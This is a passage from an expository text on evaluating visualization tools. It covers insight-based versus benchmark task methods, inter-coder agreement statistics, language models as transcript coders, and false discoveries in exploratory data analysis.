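The researchers who developed the insight method also compared it directly with benchmark tasks. Saraiya, North and Duca (2010) judged the two methods by several criteria, including the conclusions each led to, in *Comparing benchmark task and insight evaluation methods on timeseries graph visualizations*. North, Saraiya and Duca (2011) followed with a journal article on the same topic, *A comparison of benchmark task and insight evaluation methods for information visualization*.

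*An Insight- and Task-based Methodology for Evaluating Spatiotemporal Visual Analytics* (Gomez, Guo and colleagues, 2014) gives some details of the comparison. North and colleagues ran two experiments with different participants. The tasks were fairly complex and fell into the same categories as the insights, so the researchers could compare what a display helped people do on request with what it led them to notice for themselves. The insight results supported some of the benchmark findings and contradicted others.

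Disagreement of this kind is hard to interpret when the participants differ, because one group might be keener or more experienced. Gomez and colleagues point out that giving the same people both studies back to back creates other problems. Exploring first may tire people before the timed tasks, while doing the tasks first may lead them to offer a few shallow remarks in order to finish. Bautista and Carenini had students answer the set questions first, then work on a decision of their own choice while the researchers tried to measure insight.

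### Alternating tasks and exploration

Gomez and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by alternating short blocks of tasks with periods of exploration, a method they call layered insight- and task-based evaluation (LITE). They hoped that completing tasks would give people practice with each display and a sense of progress, which might make them more willing to explore.

They tested LITE on data from a public contest, a set of invented short messages from the residents of a city during an epidemic. The graph has a node for each person and each message, with an edge from every message to its author. Twenty-four people took part, mostly students. Twelve used a small graph with 10 people and 139 messages, and the other twelve used a large one with 74 people and 999 messages.

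Each participant used four layouts of the same graph. The force-directed layout spreads the nodes out by simulating physical forces between them, so a node's position doesn't indicate a time or place. The map layout puts each message where its author posted it, and the timeline layout arranges messages by date. The combined layout has dates along one axis and neighborhoods along the other. All four layouts had filters for date and neighborhood.

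After about 20 minutes of training, participants completed four search tasks with each layout. In each task, they used three facts about a message to find the fourth: its author, content, date or place. In one, they had to find where a named woman had posted about stylish watches on May 5. After each block of four tasks, participants explored the data and typed observations about whether there was an outbreak, where and when it began, how it was spreading and whether it was contained. Gomez and colleagues required at least three minutes of exploration each time because people in the pilot had more or less skipped it. The 16 tasks and four periods of exploration took 40 to 60 minutes on average.

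### Scoring claims and evidence

Gomez and colleagues wanted a score that did not require an expert in epidemics. A claim earns 2 points if the participant has not made it before. Each new data point that supports a claim earns 1 more. The score for a prompt is the sum over all the observations. In a hypothetical example, a participant types these four observations, two with the first layout and two with the second:

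| Prompt | Observation | New claim | New evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The outbreak began downtown. Three people there posted about fever on the same day. | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| First | It probably spreads through the air. | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | It began downtown. I found another post there, about chills. | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | People near the river have stomach trouble instead, like this man. | 2 | 1 | 3 |

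The participant scores 7 on the first prompt and 4 on the second. Gomez and colleagues call the result domain value, but it differs from the 1-to-5 importance score that Saraiya and colleagues used. LITE's rule gives points for novelty and evidence but not for importance or correctness, so a mistaken claim about downtown would earn 5 points if the participant cited three posts that seemed to support it.

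Two of the researchers scored all the responses independently. Their scores had a correlation of 0.87, so they mostly agreed on which responses were better. They gave exactly the same score on only 36 of the 96 prompts, and were within two points of each other on 81. Two points is the value of a whole new claim, and is nearly as large as the biggest difference between the average scores of any two layouts on the same graph, which was about 2.5. Gomez and colleagues averaged the two researchers' scores for the analysis, which reduces the effect of their disagreements.

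Some participants numbered their observations to match the questions in the prompt, and a few began with just "Yes". This made it difficult to count separate insights, so Gomez and colleagues relied on the total score. They suggest that having participants think aloud might help.

### What the four layouts did

Participants answered 96 percent of the tasks correctly, with no significant difference in accuracy between layouts. Layout had no significant main effect on response time either, which means that the four layouts did not differ reliably when Gomez and colleagues considered both graphs together. The same was true of insight scores. But participants had strong opinions about which layouts helped them understand the data:

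| Graph | Layout | Average task time (seconds) | Average insight score | "Helped me understand" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Force-directed | 49 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Small | Map | 52 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Small | Timeline | 46 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Small | Combined | 53 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Large | Force-directed | 52 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Large | Map | 72 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Large | Timeline | 57 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Large | Combined | 61 | 3.3 | 5.3 |

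The times in the table are averages across the four task types and include only correct answers. The force-directed layout was fastest on the large graph, as Gomez and colleagues mention in their summary. The timeline was slightly faster on the small graph. Gomez and colleagues recommend the force-directed layout to designers who care most about speed, but the study found no reliable overall difference, so it gives little reason to prefer that layout.

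The filters may have hidden the effects of the layouts. Recordings showed that most participants filtered often, even when the layout displayed dates or places. They were generally faster on tasks that gave both the date and the neighborhood, which let them use both filters before looking at any nodes. The experiment varied the layout, but participants could do much of the work without it. A test of layouts in a graph browser with a good search box could easily have the same problem.

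The effect of layout on insight depended on graph size, a statistically significant interaction (p = 0.035). The combined layout had the highest average score on the small graph and the lowest on the large one. Crowding is one possible reason. This layout fixes a message's position by both date and neighborhood, so 999 messages are much more likely to overlap than 139, and the software merges overlapping messages into one mark. But the researchers tested many effects, and scores for single prompts ranged from 0 to 15, so the reversal could also be due to chance.

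The ratings of understanding were much less ambiguous. Participants rated the force-directed layout well below each of the others, and nobody who used the large graph preferred that layout for any task. On the large graph, the combined layout had the highest rating for understanding but the lowest average insight score. Participants also felt least confident in their answers with the force-directed layout, although they were about as accurate with it as with the others. Oh and colleagues had found the opposite, with two groups that were similarly confident but differed in accuracy.

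The ratings could still reflect insight that LITE's rule misses, since a map can give a person a sense of how an epidemic is spreading without leading them to make more claims or cite more posts. Participants also gave their ratings after using all four layouts, so they may have marked the force-directed layout down for lacking the map and timeline they had seen in the others. The study can't distinguish these explanations from a mere feeling of understanding.

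### The effect of exploring the same data four times

The order in which participants used the layouts had a clearer effect on insight than the layouts themselves. Participants scored higher with the first layout they used than with the third or fourth, and they explored longest with the first. Scores fell partly because repeating an earlier claim earned no points, and probably also because participants got bored or had already found what was easy to find.

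Gomez and colleagues had expected this and balanced the order, so that each layout came first, second, third and fourth equally often. Balancing stops any one layout from benefiting overall, but each person's four scores are still not equivalent. The fourth score measures what a layout adds for someone who already knows the data well. Only the first measures how well a layout works for someone new to the data, and just six people started with each layout.

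Balancing also doesn't prevent misunderstandings. On the fourth layout, one participant forgot that the data was the same throughout and wrote that the outbreak seemed more spread out "this time".

### Choosing a method for a graph display

Benchmark tasks test whether people can read a graph. For the attribution graph of the Dallas prompt, an evaluator could ask which feature has the strongest direct effect on "Austin", and compare how quickly and accurately people answer with two different layouts. If people are slow or often wrong, the designer has a specific problem to fix. But people given this question already know what to look for. They could answer it in seconds, perhaps by sorting a list, without ever wondering whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

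An inferential task would test more of the reasoning. The evaluator could show participants the group of Texas features in the Dallas graph, then ask which features play the same role in a graph for a prompt about Oakland. The expected answer is the California features, if the second graph contains them. This would test whether people can recognize a middle step in a new graph after being shown one in the first.

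An open-ended session can show whether people notice the middle step without a hint, and what else they notice. It is much less useful for judging whether they are right. Under LITE's rule, a reader who claimed that the model had pictured a map of Texas, and pointed to three features as evidence, would earn 5 points even if the claim were false. The evaluator would need a separate way to check the claim, such as an intervention test.

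## How reliable insight counts and scores are

A coder has to turn an hour of talk into a list of claims before anyone can check whether the claims are true. In the earlier bicycle-hire example, the transport planner said at minute 18: "Bicycles leave the hill stations every morning and don't come back. Maybe people ride down and take the bus home." The coder counted this as one insight and gave it a domain value of 5, using judgment for both the count and the score. *Inter-coder agreement*, which is how closely independent coders' results match when they score the same material, shows how much a result depends on such judgments. It doesn't show what participants noticed but never said, or why some people say more than others.

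### From a remark to a number

An insight can be counted only if the participant says what she notices. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, recorded 640 people thinking aloud as they tried to combine four given numbers to make 24. Software checked every 20 seconds whether each person was talking enough and reminded those who weren't. Even so, the researchers had to drop 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings because those recordings contained nothing relevant to the task.

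Gaps within a recording are harder to spot. In *Visualizations at first sight*, Smuc, Mayr and colleagues asked three people what they could see in two unfamiliar printed charts of police assignments. One participant, an experienced personnel planner, reported findings that he could only have reached by working out how the charts were organized, but he often didn't mention that step, so the researchers had to infer it.

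The coder then decides where one insight ends and the next begins. *Audio Video Verbal Analysis (AVVA) for Capturing Classroom Dialogues* (2026) lists several units, including a proposition, an idea and a chain of reasoning. The planner's remark contains four propositions (bicycles leave, they don't come back, people ride down, people take the bus), two ideas and one chain of reasoning, so it could add four, two or one to the count.

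A mechanical rule for dividing speech into units makes the divisions repeatable. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) merges everything a student said between two logged actions in a tutoring program into one unit. But if an evaluator used this rule to compare two tools, the one that needed more clicks would tend to produce more units from the same speech.

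Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, used a language model to divide think-aloud sessions into units. Their 15 participants used maps, documents and AI assistants to judge proposals for data centers. Under the researchers' rules, noticing a high wastewater level and calling it concerning counts as one unit, while noticing the level and then deciding to check what residents say counts as two. They instructed the model to choose the finer division in doubtful cases. The sessions yielded 2,959 units, but the researchers warn that the counts depend on how the sessions are divided and "are not findings".

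Repeats are another source of error. If the planner later says that the hospital station on the hill empties too, she might be repeating herself, adding evidence or making a new observation. Smuc and colleagues merged all segments that expressed the same knowledge and dated the insight to its first mention. *An Exploratory Study on Visual Exploration of Model Simulations* (2019) instead labels new insights and updates to earlier ones separately. Leaving out the updates would lower its count by 19 percent. In Assor and Fekete's hospital protocol, the participant and the experimenter remove repeats together. The participant knows best whether she meant something new, but the clinicians who later code the list can't check what was removed.

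Coders also need a rule for whether remarks about the display itself count as insights. Smuc and colleagues counted them, and their table lists 61, alongside 50 insights into the police data. That makes 16.7 data insights per participant, but they report an average of 34.67 in the text. This is close to 37, the average for both kinds combined, so they probably mixed the two.

Finally, the coder assigns a category and a value. Finer categories usually mean more disagreement. In *Visualization According to Statisticians* (2023), an interview study, coders agreed on 67.7 percent of broad themes but only 51.7 percent of detailed ones. Errors in dividing remarks into insights also affect the value. If a second coder splits the planner's remark into an observation worth 3 and a hypothesis worth 5, her session's total value rises from 12 to 15, even though both coders understood her the same way.

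### Measures of agreement

*Percent agreement* is the number of items that two coders scored identically, divided by the number of items. *Correlation* measures whether one coder's scores rise and fall with the other's. If x and y are the two coders' scores for an item, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Two coders' scores can correlate perfectly even if the coders never give the same participant the same score. Suppose coder A gives five participants total scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and coder B gives them 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. Each coder's scores differ from that coder's average by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so r = 40 / √(40 × 40) = 1.

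If both coders score everyone, B's two extra points per person cancel out when the evaluator compares tools. But if A scores the sessions with one tool and B scores the sessions with the other, B's tool gains two points per person because of the coder, not the tool. Oh and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.81 as evidence that their two coders were consistent, but the correlation could be that high even if one coder found many more insights than the other. They averaged the two coders' scores, which limits the effect of any such difference. The two scorers in the LITE study also had a high correlation but often gave different scores.

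The *intraclass correlation* can take such a gap into account. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between participants. In the version that measures absolute agreement,

ICC = V(participants) / [V(participants) + V(coders) + V(residual)]

where V is variance. In the example, the participants' variance is 10, the variance between the coders' averages (6 and 8) is 2, and nothing is left over, so the ICC is 10/12, or 0.83. Another version, which measures consistency, leaves out the coder term and gives 1. A report therefore has to state which version it used. The ICC also depends on how much the participants differ. If coder A's scores had run from 4 to 8 in steps of one, the same two-point gap would have given 2.5/4.5, or 0.56.

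For categories, the usual statistic is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects percent agreement for the matches that two coders would get by chance:

κ = (O − E) / (1 − E)

O is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 remarks is a hypothesis:

| | B: hypothesis | B: not a hypothesis |
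|---|---|---|
| A: hypothesis | 10 | 5 |
| A: not a hypothesis | 5 | 80 |

They agree on 90 remarks, so O is 0.90. Each calls 15 percent of the remarks hypotheses. By chance they would both say yes 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25 percent of the time and both say no 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25 percent of the time, so E is 0.745. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or 0.61. If hypotheses had made up half the remarks, the same 90 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

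Kappa is most useful when a category is rare. The 2005 gene study found seven hypotheses among about 100 insights. A coder who never marked anything as a hypothesis would agree with the researchers about 93 percent of the time but have a kappa of zero. The gap between agreement and kappa was smaller when Pačes-Wiles and colleagues checked whether their system's sources supported its claims. Two people agreed on 88.6 percent of 185 claims, with a kappa of 0.34. The language model GPT-4o agreed with people slightly more often, on 90.0 percent of comparisons, but its kappa was only 0.20 because it accepted nearly everything.

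*Krippendorff's alpha* works on the same principle for any number of coders. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In *Charting EDA* (2024), a study of data analysis in programming notebooks, two coders reached an alpha of 0.85 on 100 randomly chosen utterances, after eight rounds of refining their rules. That is strong agreement on how to label utterances, but it does not test whether two people would divide the transcript into the same utterances, which matters at least as much in a study that counts insights.

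Agreement figures also mean little if they are calculated after the coders have talked. *Data evaluation processes of different-sized datasets* (2026) reports a kappa for its think-aloud data of 0.80 before discussion and 1.00 after it. Only the 0.80 indicates how well another team could apply the rules. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users push them, alpha among human coders rose to 0.79, but the paper says this largely reflects one person's consistent rulings.

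### Errors that careful coding leaves in

Insight counts can be a poor measure of a tool's effect even when two coders agree perfectly on a transcript, because people differ in how much they say. *PointAloud* (2026), an evaluation of software that supports thinking aloud, compares participants' words per minute with and without the software. An insight study could report words per minute for each group to show whether one talked more. Dividing insights by words would overcorrect, though, because people who see more have more to talk about.

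Motivation and knowledge of the subject have similar effects. Randomly assigning people to tools balances these differences on average, but small groups can still differ. Having each person use both tools controls for them better but can introduce order effects, as it did in the LITE study.

The experimenter affects the count too. When participants in the police study ran out of things to say, Smuc and colleagues repeatedly asked them for more, then explained the chart and asked again. The two scheduling experts produced 64 and 90 percent of their insights before the explanations, while the third participant, a data visualization expert, produced 62 percent of his afterwards. Based on these percentages and the totals in the table, one of the scheduling experts had found the most insights before the explanations, but the visualization expert had by far the most at the end. An experimenter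 who explained one tool more readily than another could reverse a comparison between them.

Thinking aloud may change how people work. In the number game, Wurgaft and colleagues found that people who thought aloud took an average of 125 seconds per problem, compared with 118 for people who did not. They solved 49 percent of the problems, compared with 53 percent, but this difference could be due to chance. The same problems were hard for both groups, so thinking aloud probably slowed people down without changing how they reasoned.

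People who explore for longer have more time to find insights. Dividing counts by session length, as Liu and Heer did, adjusts for this but can overcorrect, because the obvious findings tend to come first, which gives people who leave early a higher rate. Comparing counts at a fixed time, such as 20 minutes into the session, avoids both problems for everyone who stayed that long.

Insights from one person also depend on each other. Smuc and colleagues drew "uptake graphs", which link each insight to the earlier insights or prior knowledge it builds on. Participants had their first insight into how a chart worked after 57 seconds on average, and their first insight into the data after 122 seconds. One participant made four observations about trends that all relied on a single realization about how to read the chart. Another had a late insight into one chart that built on something he had learned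 from the other chart, which showed the same police data. Someone reading an attribution graph who mislabels a group of features early on could likewise make several later errors because of that mistake.

Analyzing several insights from one person as if each came from a different person overstates the evidence. If each person contributes m insights, and ρ is the intraclass correlation between the scores of insights from the same person, then N insights carry about as much information as N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. With six people, 20 insights each and a ρ of 0.3, the 120 insights carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. The simplest remedy is to calculate one score per person and compare those scores.

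When groups are small, chance alone can produce large differences between tools. Suppose five tools are equally good, and people report four insights on average with a standard deviation of two. The difference between the means of two groups of n people has a standard error of 2 × √(2/n). With two people per tool, as for each dataset in the 2005 study, the standard error is two insights, half the average. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tools would average about 3.3 insights per person. With 20 people per tool, it would average about one insight.

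### Clearer rules and written insights

Clearer instructions can reduce disagreement considerably. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three doctoral students label political texts using a codebook, the written rules for coding. The researchers then rewrote the codebook for one task, with sharper definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance on mixed cases. The students' alpha on the same texts rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Having already seen the texts may have helped them, but agreement also rose for most of the recent language models tested.

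Having participants write their insights down, as Kwon and colleagues did, also lets them largely decide where one insight ends and the next begins. Vande Moere and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating the Effect of Style in Information Visualization*, collected written insights online from people who used one of three versions of a scatterplot, which showed the same data in different visual and interactive styles. The kinds of insight differed between styles, but the researchers found no difference in depth, whether rated by participants or experts, or in participants' confidence. Scoring only depth would therefore have led an evaluator to conclude that style made no difference. Collecting insights online also makes larger samples practical, but evaluators aren't there to ask participants what an unclear sentence means.

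### Language models as coders

The human coders in the number-game study took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 recordings. At that rate, the 4,947 usable recordings would have taken about 816 hours. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them all in under two hours for $74.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested seven models on turning each transcript into a graph of the steps the person had tried. All seven agreed with the two human coders less than the coders agreed with each other, though the ranges overlapped a good deal for the best three. Software caught many mistakes and sent them back for correction up to five times, but some graphs still contained wrong results or numbers that were not available at that step. Such checks depend on arithmetic having right answers, so no program can check in the same way whether a remark about bicycles is one insight or two.

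Models do best at labeling text that someone has already split into segments. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models and the three students the same 14 yes-or-no tasks. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, the students' average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same models had alphas of 0.29 to 0.44 with them. The models also disagreed with each other mainly on texts the students disagreed on. An evaluator could therefore run several models and have people review the remarks that the models label differently.

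The evidence is more mixed on whether models pick out the same passages as people. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), two versions of a GPT-4o system found 56 and 29 percent of the excerpts people had chosen. In a side experiment for *Conduct Under Pressure*, three models marked passages that covered 90 of the author's 97. They also added codes the author had not thought of. These codes might be real discoveries, but such additions would raise the count in an insight study. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many extra passages a model marks as well as how many it misses.

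Scoring on a scale seems to be harder still. *Examining Students' Code Comprehension with LLMs* had GPT-5 and GPT-4o rate how well 27 high-school students understood programs, based on think-aloud transcripts. Agreement with human ratings was modest, and the models had trouble distinguishing adjacent low levels. *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025) had GPT-4o evaluate 30 websites three times each. The runs agreed 84 percent of the time on whether a usability problem was present (a kappa of 0.50), but only 56 percent on exactly how severe it was. Domain value is a similar kind of judgment, so a model's value scores are likely to be less stable than its counts. Newer models are probably more reliable, but how much more reliable they are at coding insights is an open question.

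*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95 percent accuracy can bias a result if its errors are related to what the study compares. Suppose two tools each lead to 20 insights, and a model finds all 20 in one transcript but only 18 in the other. It has found 95 percent of the insights, but its counts show a difference between equal tools. Differences in transcript length could cause this kind of bias. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) tested eight set-ups, and in every one the correctly coded transcripts were shorter on average than the others. A model might therefore code transcripts less accurately when a tool gets people to talk at length.

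Pačes-Wiles and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to split their transcripts into units and GPT-5.4 to assign the first codes. One researcher reviewed every unit and code, and two others coded a tenth of the material without seeing the earlier codes. This independent check matters because a reviewer who sees the model's code first may accept a doubtful one they would not have chosen.

### What a study should report

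*Vibe to Code* (2026), a small study of people designing with AI tools, is a good example of checkable reporting. It states that each new prompt starts a unit, that the study left out the 16 of 50 units that came from practice, and that the second coder was a doctoral student new to the coding scheme. The two coders agreed on 274 of 306 yes-or-no judgments. The paper also gives the number of units per person, which shows that one of the five participants supplied 12 of the remaining 34 units.

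For readers to check an insight count, a report needs to include:

- **The session:** what the experimenter told participants, when the experimenter prompted or helped them, and what ended the session.
- **The counting rule:** where one insight ends and the next begins, with examples, and how the coders treated repeats, updates and remarks about the tool.
- **The coders:** who they were, what they knew about the subject, and whether they knew which tool the participant was using.
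- **Agreement before discussion:** separate figures for finding insights, assigning categories and scoring value, along with the size of the sample and how often each coder used each category.
- **Any language model:** its version and instructions, how much its answers changed between runs, and its agreement with people on transcripts from each tool.
- **Results for each participant:** insights, session length and words spoken, including for people whose recordings the researchers could not use.
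- **The insights themselves:** the full list with its codes, so that another team can recount them under a different rule.

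## Studies where the true findings are known in advance

Two coders can agree perfectly on how many insights a participant reported even if most of those insights are false. Scoring usually credits the tool for each one, so a tool can score well because participants reported many false insights. A tool that shows people more patterns also shows them more noise, some of which they may report as a finding, and this is called a *false discovery*.

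With real data, evaluators often can't tell which findings are false. Some experimenters therefore use *planted truth*, facts they build into a dataset, a collection of documents or an AI model, so they can mark each reported finding right or wrong.

### The arithmetic of false discovery

Suppose someone compares groups in a dataset of random numbers and counts a difference as real if it passes a statistical test at the usual 5 percent threshold. Each comparison has a 95 percent chance of correctly finding no difference, so the chance of at least one false discovery in 20 independent comparisons is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

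Real datasets contain some real patterns. Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, give the example of an analyst who tests 100 possible correlations, 10 of which are real. The test has 80 percent power, meaning that it detects a real correlation 80 percent of the time. The analyst will find about 8 of the 10 real correlations. Of the 90 that are noise, 5 percent will also pass, which is 4.5 on average. That makes 12.5 findings, and 4.5/12.5, or 36 percent, are false. In general, if a share *r* of the comparisons are real,

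share of findings that are false = threshold × (1 − *r*) / [threshold × (1 − *r*) + power × *r*]

This can mislead an evaluator who compares two tools by counting insights. Suppose tool A leads people to make 20 comparisons and tool B leads them to make 100, and both sets include the same 10 real patterns:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 20 | 100 |
| Real patterns found | 8 | 8 |
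| False discoveries | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Insight count | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| Share of insights that are false | 6% | 36% |

Tool B's count is almost half as high again as tool A's, but all of the extra insights are noise.

People reading charts usually don't apply a 5 percent threshold. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to explore census data, almost none tested whether the differences they saw were meaningful. In another study, the same researchers found that people tended to treat even slight differences as insights. If tool B's users accepted 20 percent of the noise as real instead of 5 percent, they would report 18 false discoveries along with the 8 real patterns, and 69 percent of their findings would be false.

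A larger dataset only partly prevents false findings because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, people often filter the data down to a small group, such as unmarried people with doctorates, and chance differences are common in small groups.

### Twenty-eight students and 155 insights

In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured how often people report noise as insight and found that over 60 percent of the insights were false. Zgraggen's dissertation, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (2018), gives the details.

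The researchers invented two kinds of dataset. One described customers of a shopping website, with 12 attributes such as age, income and monthly purchases, and the other described people's sleep, with 10 attributes. To create correlations that were known in advance, a program sorted the attributes into random pairs and gave each pair a random correlation, positive or negative. Attributes from different pairs were unrelated. The program then generated either 300 or 1,000 records, using realistic averages and ranges. Every participant received a newly generated dataset with different pairs.

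The participants were 28 university students who had all taken introductory statistics and had some experience with data tools. After a 15-minute tutorial, they explored the data for up to 15 minutes with a program that draws bar charts and heat maps and lets users link and filter them. The researchers told them the data was "a small but representative sample" and asked for "any reliable observations". Participants thought aloud and typed the observations they wanted to report, while the researchers recorded their screens, voices and eye movements.

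The researchers could mark about 70 percent of the insights as true or false by looking at how the program had generated the data. If a student wrote that age and purchases were correlated, the claim was true only if the program had paired those attributes. For more complicated claims, such as one about the average age in a region, they generated 100 million records from the same model and checked the claim against those.

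They had already excluded insights that came from misreading the display, which is what "incorrect" meant in the 2005 gene study. The students had read their charts correctly, but many of the patterns they saw held only in the sample. Multiplying the averages per person by 28 gives these totals:

| What the student claimed | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| There is a pattern | 28 | 91 |
| There is no pattern | 35 | 1 |

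On average, 37.5 percent of a student's claims were correct, so "over 60 percent" were false. These figures include claims that there was no pattern, nearly all of which were true. Among claims that there was a pattern, the average student's false discovery rate was 74 percent.

After each session, the researcher and the student watched the recording with the student's eye movements overlaid, and the researcher asked what the student had been comparing at each step. In these reviews, the researcher identified 620 comparisons that the students had made but not reported, about 22 each. Adding the 155 reported insights gives 775 comparisons, only 12 percent of which led to a false claim of a pattern. The claims were mostly false because real patterns were rare, not because the students were especially gullible. Ten attributes can form 45 pairs, and only 5 of those pairs were correlated, so someone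 who picked pairs at random and called them correlated would have been wrong about 90 percent of the time.

The students also missed most of the planted correlations. Each dataset contained five or six, but the average student correctly reported only one pattern. Some of the correlations were probably too weak to see in a few hundred records. The error rates don't include these misses because the researchers scored only what students wrote down.

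A false discovery can also affect the rest of a session. One student wrongly concluded that people who fall asleep faster sleep better, then spent the remaining time looking for what affects how fast people fall asleep.

Zgraggen warns that the error rate could differ greatly with other people, tools and data. The rate depends heavily on how much noise the researchers added. The students also lost nothing by being wrong, and about a quarter of them mentioned wanting to check an insight with a statistical test, so they may have meant some of their reports as hunches.

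### Testing the insights afterwards

The researchers then translated each insight into a statistical test, to see whether the tests would reject the false ones. Zgraggen explains the options with a story about Jean, a charity worker who wants to know whether thank-you gifts persuade new donors to give again. Jean looks at ten years of records, one year at a time. In nine of those years about half the donors returned, but in 2016, when the gift was a USB drive, noticeably more did. The data is random, so the USB drive had no effect. Yet a test of the 2016 figures alone gives a p-value of 0.028, which is below the 5 percent threshold for significance.

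Jean's colleagues could test the idea on new data, or they could take the other nine comparisons into account. A common way to account for them is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5 percent divided by the number of tests, the second with twice that, and so on. It accepts every result up to the last one that passes. With ten tests, if no other result passes, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.005, so Jean's finding fails.

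The researchers tried three versions on the students' insights:

- **Same data, reported insights only.** They tested each insight on the data the student had explored, and corrected for the number of insights that student had reported. The false discovery rate fell from 74 to 11 percent.
- **New data.** They generated a fresh dataset from the same model and tested the insights on that.
- **Same data, all comparisons.** They included the 620 unreported comparisons in the correction.

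The last two brought the rate down to about 5 percent (4.6 and 6.2). Zgraggen emphasizes the gap between 11 percent and 5 percent because it shows the harm done by ignoring unreported comparisons. But most of the improvement came from running any test at all. Most of the false insights were differences too small to pass even the most lenient version of the test, so the students' main problem was judging by eye how large a difference must be to mean something.

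Testing also rejects some true insights. One student correctly reported that slightly more women than men got more sleep, but all three versions rejected this insight.

New data is the easiest option for an evaluator, because a program that generated one dataset can generate another. Analysts with real data often can't get more, and reconstructing every comparison from eye movements is impractical outside a laboratory. Zhao and colleagues built a system that guesses the comparisons instead. It treats an unfiltered chart as a plain description, a filtered chart as a test of whether the filtered group differs from everyone, and two side-by-side charts with opposite filters as a test of whether the two groups differ. Users can correct or delete its guesses.

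### Why another study found far fewer errors

Battle and Heer (2019) found a much lower error rate among people using Tableau, a commercial charting program. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and Insights*, put this rate at about 20 percent in one place and at most 25 percent in another. They also quote Battle and Heer's conclusion that "participants were cautious analysts".

Battle and Heer suggested that their participants were better with data than Zgraggen's students and that their tasks were more focused. The difference in tasks probably matters more. Battle and Heer asked, for example, which of four aircraft parts appears to get damaged the most. A participant can answer that by finding the longest bar in a chart of the records, and one of the four options has to be right. Zgraggen's students had to decide which patterns to report, and most of the patterns they could find were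 noise.

The two studies also differed in what made a finding true. Pu and Kay, in *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization*, distinguish tasks that require generalizing beyond the data from tasks that don't, such as searching listings for a house to buy. If the longest bar in a chart of aircraft damage is for the tail, then "the tail has the most damage in these records" is true even if next year's records look different. In the sleep study, a student could read the data carefully and still be wrong about sleepers in general.

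Finally, the percentages have different denominators. Battle and Heer's is the share of all answers that were wrong, so it should be compared with Zgraggen's 62.5 percent, not the 74 percent. The gap is still large, but it is weak evidence about whether Tableau users are more careful than students, because an evaluator can get a low error rate by asking questions that the chart answers and a high one by asking people to generalize from noisy data.

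### Whether looking at a chart is a significance test

Correcting for 620 unreported comparisons makes sense only if each was something like a significance test. Zhao and colleagues argue that most charts should count as tests unless the user says otherwise, because what people see in one chart influences what they look at next. According to Pu and Kay, Hullman and Heer replied that an analyst may just be getting to know the data, or may be combining it with prior knowledge, which a significance test ignores.

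In *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, Hullman and Gelman (2021) propose instead that a person looking at a chart is checking a model, comparing the data with what they would expect if their current understanding were right. For example, a real estate agent who plots house prices against living area already expects larger houses to cost more. A significance test would check whether the data is compatible with no relationship, which the agent never believed. The agent learns more from the houses far from the expected line.

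Hullman and Gelman cite the experiment by Zgraggen and colleagues as evidence that people draw conclusions from charts without checking them. They criticize software that makes patterns easy to find while hiding uncertainty, and they want tools to let people state what they expect and compare it with the data.

Pu and Kay take a middle position. They agree that correcting for multiple tests is the wrong remedy for someone who wants an estimate or a prediction. But they argue that searching freely through data leads to unreliable conclusions under any theory of statistics, because people learn chance patterns in their sample along with real ones. They suggest regularization, which pulls extreme results towards a more typical value, more strongly when there is less data.

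In Jean's problem, suppose there were 100 new donors each year, and 61 of them gave again in 2016 compared with the usual 50. Chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If past experience suggests that the true rate varies between years with a standard deviation of only 2 points, the 2016 result gets a weight of 2²/(2² + 5²), or 0.14. The estimate for 2016 is then 50 + 0.14 × 11, or about 51.5 percent. Jean can ask whether a gain of a point and a half is worth the price of the USB drives, without having to decide whether the result is significant.

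The objection affects the remedy more than the measurement. Zgraggen and colleagues judged most insights true or false based on how they had generated the data, so a claim that two unrelated attributes were correlated was false whatever the student had in mind. But some students may not have meant to make a claim about people outside the sample. Experimenters could find out by asking participants to label each insight as a description of the data, a hunch to check or a firm conclusion.

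### Stating a belief before seeing the data

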